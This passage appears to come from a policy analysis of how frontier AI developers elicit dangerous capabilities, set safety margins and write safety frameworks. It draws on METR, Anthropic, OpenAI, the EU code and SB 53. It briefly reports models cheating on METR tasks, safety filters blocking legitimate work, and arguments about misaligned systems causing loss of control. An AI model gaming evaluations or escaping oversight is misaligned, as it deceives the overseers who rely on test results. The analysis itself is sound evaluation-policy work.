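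Scores can also change while the model and the elicitation effort stay the same. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a revised task suite, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and random noise, and only a small part to its new testing software. If a framework had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it without becoming more capable.

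The table expresses several such changes in doublings of the horizon. Each doubling is worth ten points on the invented suite.

| Model | What changed | Horizon before | Horizon after | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | METR's task suite | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −1.2 |
| o3 | METR's task suite | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | METR's task suite | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 0.6 |
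| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cheating counted as success | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes | 0.5 |
| Best models in AISI's cyber tests | 20 times as many tokens | 2 hours | 14 hours | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counted as success | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 4.5 |

Only the AISI row reports an elicitation gap. The other rows concern the measure itself, and a margin has to cover errors in that too. The last row is an extreme case, and METR regarded neither figure as robust.

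Errors in a test matter less when the threshold is another model's result on the same test than when it is a fixed number of hours or points, because the errors can shift both results in the same direction. After METR dropped seven faulty tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 both rose by about 28%, so the comparison between them hardly changed. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 had the same advantage.

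AISI's sevenfold increase came only from extra tokens. The hypothetical developer has already allowed for these in A, so it shouldn't add the AISI gap to M as well.

### The verdict on the invented model

METR's 2024 experiment suggests two margins for the invented model. If further work would add as much as METR added to GPT-4, the total is 51 + 8 = 59%, one point below the threshold. If it would add as much as OpenAI's post-training did, the total is 51 + 25 = 76%, and the model fails by 16 points.

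The smaller gain is the better comparison, because the developer is testing a finished product rather than a raw model. A gain in points on one suite doesn't transfer exactly to another, so the developer might assume that further work removes the same share of the remaining failures. METR's own work removed 8 of 70 points of failure, and OpenAI's removed 25 of 95. The same shares of the developer's 49 points of failure would be 5.6 and 12.9 points. The totals would then be about 57% and 64%, and both verdicts would stay the same.

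The pass at 59% still does not show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, because the 8 points cover only missed elicitation. Adding another 8.5 points for random errors in the score and the slope brings the total to 67.5%, before the developer allows for later gains or doubt about the threshold.

The developer might change that by continuing a sample of its failed attempts to 100 million tokens. If the results clearly showed that gains shrink as the budget grows, the projection would fall from 51% to about 45%, and most of the error in the slope would disappear. Adding 8 points for missed elicitation and 6 for sampling error would then give 59%, leaving one point for everything that happens after the test.

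## What company frameworks and the EU code require

The invented developer has so far chosen its own attacker, budget and margin. Real developers have published rules for these choices in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and seven of these also commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities in testing. The other two are xAI and Magic, which METR also singles out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. A precise threshold offers little protection if the company can choose how hard to try to bring out the model's capabilities, as the first test of GPT-4 Turbo showed.

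Some of these rules now have legal weight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for models that pose systemic risks. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

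Few of the texts contain numbers. In the table, "in words" means that the text describes a standard without a figure.

| Text | Elicitation effort | When to test or report again | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | 1% of compute | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months | 6 times the effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | In words | 4 times the effective compute, or 6 months | In words |
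| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None stated | New risk report every 3 to 6 months | None stated |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | In words | In words | In words |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | In words | In words | In words |
| EU code (2025) | In words | Updated report every 6 months for the most capable models | In words |

### Whose resources the evaluators must match

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to use 1% of compute for elicitation, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). An auditor could check this, but the rule doesn't account for how much an attacker could spend. If compute were the only cost, a company that spent $300 million on training a model would spend $3 million on elicitation, about as much as the attacker with a seven-figure budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. For a model that cost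 $5 million, it would spend $50,000, although the attackers might have just as much money.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the percentage with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required evaluators to show that researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Evaluators had to assume that someone might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so they tested versions of the model without safety training.

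The policy allowed evaluators to "extrapolate" from a smaller budget than the attacker's, but didn't specify how close the two had to be. The invented developer, which tested with 10 million tokens against an attacker's 1 billion, could plausibly claim to comply. So could a developer that tested with 100 million, whose projection would be much more reliable.

The fixed minimum was just basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, which is roughly where METR's 2024 procedure begins. Evaluators only had to "consider" what scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting might add.

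Version 2.2 also used an inability argument to decide which thieves to guard against. Its security standard for the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, did not require protection against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or against about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. If evaluators underestimated what a state could elicit from the model, Anthropic would also have protected it too weakly against theft by a state.

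Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also tries to approximate the full ability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The effort also depends on access, so if OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it fine-tunes the model for the dangerous task, as it did with gpt-oss. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

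The EU code is stricter. It requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and evaluators must match or exceed the realistic elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model the way it will be used, for instance with equivalent tools and scaffolds. A developer that matched its attacker would have little left to estimate in A, because it would have measured the attacker's result directly.

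To match the criminal group's computation, the invented developer would have to raise its limit on each attempt from $8 to $800. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would then cost up to $800,000 instead of $8,000. The developer could argue that a budget of $800 per attempt isn't realistic for five criminals, and the code gives no figure for deciding whether that's right.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has no elicitation standard. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to share what it finds. Attackers now appear in the thresholds and in the arguments about safeguards. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the threshold describes a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes, which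 is much more specific than "realistic attackers". Evaluators would arguably need a comparable team to show that a model falls below this threshold, but the policy doesn't require one.

### What ends the testing

None of these texts has a stopping rule like METR's. Under version 2.2, the end of testing depended partly on a target date, as Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and the resulting decision within about a month of the event that triggered them. Evaluators also had to explain the results and check that they reflected the model's abilities rather than problems with the test. This requirement resembles METR's sorting of failures, but it doesn't include METR's classes or exit conditions.

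Under the policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would by default act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this could go on for a substantial period with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold. Such a default lets evaluators stop testing at any point, but if they stop too early, the company has to apply safeguards that the model may not need. METR's rule for a confidence interval that includes the threshold creates the same incentive not to stop early.

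Version 3.4 contains no such default for Anthropic's own decisions. Its recommendations for the whole industry do put the burden of proof on developers, who should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own, because if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers could set the pace.

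The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment, which also suggest an order of work:

- A *relative assessment* compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe.
- A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a particular skill that attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
- A *threat simulation* has people attempt much of the attack, with and without the model.

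A developer can stop at the first assessment that shows the risk is acceptable, although the Forum notes that practice is often less orderly.

Stopping after a relative assessment saves a lot of work, but differences in elicitation can distort the comparison. The Forum recommends prompting the models consistently and taking care to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. The older model may also have been judged safe using outdated methods. Suppose a developer judged a model safe because it scored 45% against a threshold of 60%, and a new scaffold has since raised its score to 65%. A new model that scores 63% with the same scaffold looks safer than the old one, but both are above the threshold. The developer should therefore check the old model against the threshold again before using it as a reference.

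### When the testing starts again

Anthropic's first policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. In 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The six months were meant to account for improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, and Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure those improvements.

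A longer interval gives evaluators time to try more methods, so they should miss less. But others also have more time to improve on the result, so the part of M that covers later gains has to grow. The amount of progress in six months can also vary widely, since a scaffold like Naptime's could appear in the second week. Version 2.2 partly allowed for this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for the policy, order a full assessment early.

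In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions rely on early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or change the alert threshold.

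This approach explicitly ties the margin to the interval between tests. If the invented developer expected its models to gain 9 points before the next tests, its alert threshold would have to be 51% or lower, and the criminal group's projected score of 51% would already set off the alert.

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 instead lists events that require a new assessment, including significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it or publishing its weights. This trigger is useful because such a change can immediately increase A without changing the measured score.

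Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer ties testing to effective compute. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. Each report must include capability evaluation results, but the policy doesn't require evaluators to repeat the elicitation. Anthropic could therefore reuse a model's original scores in a new report, even if outsiders had since built much better scaffolds for it.

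The EU code also has companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### The sixfold buffer and what replaced it

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the only one in the table with a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the model and the dangerous level. Anthropic tested again only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a new model could use up most of the buffer before its next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey would each exceed that factor.

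On the invented suite, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, so the sixfold buffer equals 11.7 points. To pass, the model would have to score 48.3% or less. Its measured score of 41% would pass, but the 51% projected for the criminal group would fail. Even a numerical margin therefore needs a rule about which score to apply it to.

The buffer also has to suit the interval between tests. At the rates in METR's January 2026 update, 11.7 points correspond to 3.4 to 5 months of progress, longer than the original three-month interval but shorter than the later six-month one. The comparison is rough because those rates include the effect of larger training runs, which could trigger a new test sooner.

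Anthropic never fully applied its rule. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, kept on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. One round of tests was three days late. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

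The 2024 revision dropped both the buffer and the 1% rule. Anthropic argued that specific methods may become outdated and that the science of evaluations was too immature to set an exact buffer size. Both points are fair, but Anthropic could identify these lapses because the rule was specific. If the policy had required only an adequate margin, nobody could have said with confidence that the company had fallen short.

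*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI's analysis of the 2026 rewrite, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. That is a good reason to drop a buffer that nobody can measure, but not to leave out everything an outsider could check, such as the token budget, the number of methods tried or the gain from the last method.

Version 2.2 had replaced the buffer with a qualitative requirement that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. The margin therefore covered ordinary progress but not surprising advances. It arguably also didn't cover an attacker with strong RL infrastructure, like the one in the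 gpt-oss study.

Evaluators also had to leave headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products in the months after the test. They informally forecast how much widely available elicitation would improve and how the model would score in the next round. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate, and it didn't specify how much headroom was enough. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. That is sensible when the margin is thin, because the margin then has less further training to cover.

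For automated AI research, the policy created a margin by using a test easier than the capabilities its two thresholds describe. Anthropic could rule out both thresholds if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once models can do those tasks, the test can no longer rule out either threshold. METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 is well inside that range. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the lower threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

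### When the threshold changes

A company can also widen or narrow its safety margin by redefining a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at significant help to people such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Version 3.4 instead describes a model that can replace the scarce experts needed for such weapons, and it includes damage comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold arguably requires a more capable model, but it covers less damaging weapons.

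The threshold for automated AI research changed too. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Version 3.1, from April, compared the actual rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI. Version 3.4, from July, adds a comparison with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such a contribution. A model that met the earlier definition might therefore not meet the later one.

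Anthropic explains in the changelog that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has proved hard to define. The new wording may well be better, but it changes the threshold, so a model's distance from it in April can't be compared with its distance in July. Developers should state which version of a threshold their margin refers to.

### The safety margin in the EU code

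The EU code requires companies to divide each systemic risk into tiers. METR quotes the conditions: the tiers must be measurable and defined by what models can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. A company then has to include a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take into account uncertainty about:

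- the source of the risk, for example because the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off

The first two items cover later gains and missed elicitation. The third matters less for an inability argument, which does not rely on safeguards. The list leaves out uncertainty about whether the threshold is in the right place, although a company could allow for that by setting its tiers cautiously.

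The reference to past accuracy is the most practical part, because it gives companies a reason to compare their old projections with what happened. If the invented developer's projections for its last four models had been 6 points too low on average, it would have trouble defending a margin of less than 6 points for the new one. But the code doesn't say how large a margin is appropriate, and a company with a short record has few past projections to base one on.

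### Who checks the result

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below the thresholds. The same two people approve the Risk Reports under version 3.4. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve a report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small.

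Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model in the report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. People inside the company or its governing bodies decide whether each condition is met. The Trust can also request a review at other times.

The rules for reviewers are stronger. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they must have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and know how these can mislead. They see an almost unredacted report and publish their findings, including any disagreement with its main claims. A good reviewer would ask how hard the evaluators had tried to elicit the model's capabilities. But the reviewer reads the report and isn't required to test the model, so the review can't show whether another team would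 have reached a higher score. A separate annual review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, according to excerpts that METR collected. Those threat models define the adversary, so by approving them the group also helps determine how much elicitation is enough.

The EU code goes further by requiring companies to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar in safety to a model that has already been through the process or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. An outside team that tries its own methods can provide the contest that METR's 2024 guidelines recommend, if it has enough time and access.

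California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It doesn't specify how much elicitation is enough or how large the safety margin should be, so the legal standard depends on what each company writes in its framework.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promised a sixfold buffer and couldn't demonstrate it might face a fine, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to keep an "appropriate" margin. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise in that policy would presumably not, by itself, violate the framework that the law covers.

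### How the frameworks scored

In a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match the efforts of potential threat actors.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives the median and this hypothetical company's score for each of the study's four parts.

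| Part of the framework | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies have the least to copy from each other in risk analysis and evaluation, where the best possible score is lowest. This category covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept. Without a stated tolerance, it is hard to say how large a safety margin should be. The invented developer might be 90% confident that its model is below the threshold, but it can't know whether it needs to be 99% confident.

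Stelling and colleagues also found that many commitments depend on phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". These phrases let companies adapt to new methods but make it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

The scores reflect whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company follows it. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would probably have earned credit for being specific, even though some of Anthropic's evaluations weren't designed to establish it. Companies can also do more than their frameworks require. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss study gave a rough dollar figure for the attacker's budget, though OpenAI's framework doesn't set one.

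Both comparisons of company frameworks also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. METR's count of seven companies with a commitment on elicitation used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had a standard for elicitation that version 3.4 lacks.

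## How cautious the margin should be

When a model is near a threshold, a developer can err by putting costly safeguards on a harmless model or by releasing a dangerous one without them. The second mistake is usually much worse, and the greater the difference, the wider the safety margin should be.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the model is over the capability threshold, C the cost of the stronger safeguards, and L the loss they would avert if the model is over it. Applying the safeguards costs C whatever the model can do, while leaving them off costs pL on average. The developer should therefore apply them when:

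p > C / L

A fruit grower can use the same rule for frost. If covering the trees costs $1,000 and would save a crop worth $20,000, it is worth doing whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

L is smaller than the damage from a successful attack. Suppose that, without the safeguards, a model above the threshold adds a 2% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million. If the safeguards would stop half of such attacks, L is $100 million. If the safeguards cost $1 million, L/C is 100, and the developer should apply them unless it is at least 99% sure that the model is below the threshold.

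The same ratio sets the size of the margin. The invented developer projected a score of 51% for the criminal group, nine points below the threshold. Let D be the number of points by which the true score, including later gains, exceeds that projection. Suppose the developer thinks D is as likely to be above 4 points as below, and gives it a 10% chance of being above 11. A symmetrical bell curve and a log-normal curve fit those two judgements equally well, but the log-normal curve is skewed and allows for occasional very large gaps.

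| L/C | Confidence needed | Margin with the bell curve | Margin with the skewed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 90% | 11 points | 11 points |
| 20 | 95% | 13 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 99% | 17 points | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 21 points | 46 points |

With the developer's nine-point margin, the model has an 18% chance of being over the threshold under the bell curve and 15% under the skewed one. Either way, safeguards are worth applying if the harm they would avert in a model over the threshold is more than about six times their cost. If that harm is 100 times the cost, the margin has to cover 99% of plausible gaps, and its size differs by 8 points between the two curves.

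Past results can't show which curve is right. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of gaps exceed its margin, a developer would need about 300 earlier comparisons without a larger gap. With only four earlier models, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than 53% of gaps exceed the margin. A 99% margin therefore depends mostly on a judgement about rare, large gaps. The 66 points that Naptime added to GPT-4 Turbo's score suggest that the skewed curve is the safer choice.

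### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes no loss below the threshold and the full loss L above it, but a model at 58% probably gives an attacker nearly as much help as one at 61%. A developer could replace L with a loss that rises with the score, but it would need to estimate the harm at every score, and few developers have an estimate even for the threshold.

A company can also add safeguards in steps, such as filtering one kind of request or restricting a product to vetted customers. C should then be the added cost of the next step, and L the additional loss it would avert, given the safeguards already in place. A model with strong filters may not need a second layer of safeguards even if p is well above zero.

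The rule uses average losses, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe that society couldn't recover from, so their acceptable probability is lower than C/L.

The developer bears most of C, but the public bears most of L. A company that counted only its own legal and commercial losses might arrive at a ratio of 5, while the public would arrive at 500. This is a good reason for a regulator or another outside body to set the ratio, or at least for companies to publish the one they use.

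### Weights that nobody can recall

Elicitation methods keep improving, and the margin has to cover those improvements for as long as anyone uses the model. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, the developer can't take them back. Suppose new methods add one point a month to the invented model's score. If that pace holds, a developer that retests every six months needs 6 points for later gains, while one that publishes the weights needs 36 points to cover three years.

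A model may gain a dangerous capability through fine-tuning even if its developer deliberately tried to prevent it. AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and found the filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

This is a convincing case for wide margins on published weights. It is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can test it again and add safeguards when a new scaffold appears. The weights could still be stolen, but the developer can weight the resulting loss by the probability of theft, and may find that better security is a less burdensome way to reduce that expected loss than a wider margin.

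L is also smaller if attackers will soon have an equally capable model from elsewhere. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards on a closed model might therefore delay attackers by only about half a year. That delay can still be very valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws, so L should include its value.

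### When several teams each add a buffer

The objection to wide margins is that they accumulate. One team lowers the threshold, another sets the test's alert score below that, and the evaluators add an allowance for capabilities that elicitation missed. Together, these margins can lead to expensive safeguards for a model that is far from dangerous.

Suppose three teams each add a margin large enough to cover their own source of error with 95% confidence. If the errors are independent, equally large and follow bell curves, the three margins together cover about 99.8% of cases. A ratio of 20 would justify each margin on its own, but no team chose the ratio of roughly 450 that the combined margin implies.

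Anthropic stacked margins this way in 2024. It used "yellow lines", test results meant to give warning before a model became dangerous, and added the sixfold buffer in effective compute. Its teams informally estimated how likely a model they had tested was to cross these lines after three more months of better elicitation, without further pretraining. The estimates were roughly 30% for the autonomous replication line, roughly 30% for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyber.

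At a ratio of 100, all three figures would justify safeguards if they were probabilities of reaching the dangerous level itself. They were probabilities of reaching the warning line, so the probability of reaching the dangerous level was lower by an unknown amount. A developer needs that probability to use the cost-loss rule, and stacking buffers makes it harder to estimate.

Unnecessary safeguards do visible harm. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers, the filters that block suspicious exchanges, triggered in 42% of cases on the FrontierBench benchmark, and in 5% after Anthropic narrowed them for Claude Opus 5. Customers who lose legitimate work to a filter have reason to switch to a less careful company. Staff who have sat through several false alarms may start labelling failures generously or arguing for a higher threshold, which would remove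 the protection the margin was meant to provide.

Separate buffers add up to excessive caution only if the errors are independent. If all three teams went wrong because they lacked the same scaffold, their errors rise together, and the three margins combined still cover only 95% of cases. Elicitation errors are probably partly correlated. The sensible remedy is for one group to set the total margin and list what it covers, which removes the double counting without assuming that everything will go well.

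False alarms are also a reason to look for cheaper safeguards. When C is lower, it is worth acting at a lower probability, so a company that halves the cost of its filters can justify being more cautious about its models.

### Cheap tests for models that are far from danger

A third view is that evaluators should do little elicitation on weak models and rely on a large margin instead. A full evaluation is expensive and may reveal little if nearly every score is zero. The developer can use an easier version of the test, set a low alert threshold, and prepare the full evaluation for the first model that reaches that threshold. If the developer can't predict how scores on the easy test relate to scores on the real one, it has to set the threshold even lower.

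Adding a margin in place of further elicitation does save money, but the margin has to be very large because the gap between decent and excellent elicitation is hard to predict. Even a 60-point margin would not have covered what the first test of GPT-4 Turbo missed. Basic prompting, tools and fine-tuning are cheap enough that a developer should use them anyway and save money by skipping the later, slower refinements.

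Easy tests also depend on warning signs appearing in time. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor so closely that it arrives before the next round of tests. Or the two may appear together, for example because both depend on a third factor, such as a new elicitation method that suddenly improves both. In the second case, a margin on the precursor test gives no warning, however wide it is.

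These objections matter less when the easy test is a simplified version of the dangerous task than when it measures a different skill that evaluators merely expect to develop first. A model that can do the full task should usually manage the simplified one. The approach is becoming less useful for leading models anyway. thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated and that the company now relies on impressions.

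### If evaluations can't set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart reject the search for the right margin. If evaluators can't put an upper bound on a model's ability, they can't know that any fixed number of points covers what they missed. Untried scaffolds and training methods might bring out more ability, and Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from material in its prompt while it works. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might therefore pick up the missing skills during an attack.

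In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with third-party experts reviewing the justifications. For existing models, the main assumptions match premises of the standard inability argument, including adequate elicitation. For future models, they add seven more, including that precursors are necessary for the dangerous ability and that forecasts are accurate. They would have development of high-risk systems stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

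The cost-loss rule partly answers them, because it needs only a probability. A grower can use it to decide when to cover the trees without being able to prove that there will be no frost. But the grower has decades of weather records, while a developer has evidence from only a few models and no record of attacks with the next one. If that evidence can't bring the estimate of p below C/L, the developer should apply the safeguards under the rule, so Barnett and Thiergart's scepticism leads to caution here too.

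Halting development is much more expensive than filtering requests, so the rule can justify filtering without justifying a halt. For example, the same p could justify safeguards that cost $1 million but not a halt that costs $1 billion. A halt makes more sense where safeguards would come too late. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could itself lead to loss of control, so a test after training may be too late.

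The rule works best for misuse. For criminals with a known budget, a probability based on good experiments is uncertain but still useful. For a misaligned system acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation, and adding ten points to a test score wouldn't help.

### Treating a model as over the threshold

Companies have already applied safeguards to models without establishing that the models were dangerous. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them.

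Anthropic had tested for biological risks in many ways. It ran trials measuring how much the model helped people with the steps of acquiring a bioweapon, and had experts probe the model for dangerous assistance. Other tests covered virology, laboratory work, computational biology and ways to evade the screening of DNA orders. This breadth makes it less likely that Anthropic missed a dangerous skill entirely. It doesn't show how hard the evaluators pushed the model on each test, but that matters less when the uncertain result leads to stronger safeguards.

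A developer that classifies a model at a higher safety level as a precaution still has to show that the model is below the next level. Anthropic no longer had to show that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, but since it did not apply ASL-4 safeguards, it still had to show that the model lacked the abilities that would require them. The evaluations included separate expert testing for ASL-4. A developer that saves effort on the lower threshold should therefore put some of it into testing for the next one, where a missed ability would leave the model with safeguards that are too weak.

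OpenAI has made similar decisions. It treated ChatGPT agent as over its High threshold for biology, and GPT-5.3-Codex as over its High threshold for cybersecurity, because it couldn't rule out that they were. For the same reason, it treated GPT-6 Astra as over the Critical threshold before designating it Critical. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker controls.

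One confirmed case doesn't show how often such precautions are needed. A developer could say "could not rule it out" about a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Both exceed the limit at a ratio of 100, but at 2% a modest amount of extra testing might show that the safeguards are unnecessary, while at 60% the developer should probably spend the money on better safeguards. Companies' decisions would be much easier to judge if they also published their estimate of p.

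The default also weakens the incentive to test. A company that intends to apply the safeguards anyway gains little commercially from learning that they were needed. But it still needs to know how far over the threshold the model might be, because that affects how strong the safeguards need to be.

### A threshold judged uncrossed

Anthropic reached the opposite kind of verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities, under a policy that sets these two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 means that a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons.

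The argument relies largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the evaluations, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce experts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the company holds its CB-2 judgement of that model "with some uncertainty". As with gpt-oss and o3, relying on the comparison makes the judgement about the newer model uncertain too. Errors could build up over several releases if each model is only slightly better than the last.

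Comparisons between models can also depend on the budget. thezvi notes that on two cyber benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours per attempt but fell behind with six. An evaluator who tested only the shorter budget would have underestimated the gap between them. In another pair, the new model might pull ahead with more time.

A more basic dispute concerns which weaknesses should disqualify a model. Anthropic cited Opus 5's unproductive checking of its own work and its tendency to over-engineer because it misjudged the scope of tasks. thezvi finds this unconvincing because "what matters is what a smart user can elicit", and argues that no sensible user would let the model idle for eight hours in a 24-hour, $10,000 study without stepping in or trying again.

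Anthropic could answer that CB-2 is about replacing experts. If a user needs a leading scientist to notice that the model has designed the wrong experiment, the model hasn't replaced the scientist. That argument holds for scientific mistakes, but anyone can notice that a program has done nothing for eight hours. METR's 2024 guidelines would probably class that failure as spurious, so it shouldn't count as evidence of inability until the evaluators have tried to fix it. They could tell the model to limit its checks, interrupt it when it idles, and see whether it still fails.

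The objection concerns Opus 5, and it applies to Opus 5.5 only to the extent that the newer model's disqualifying weaknesses are of the same kind. Failures of scientific judgement would support Anthropic's verdict much better than bad working habits would.

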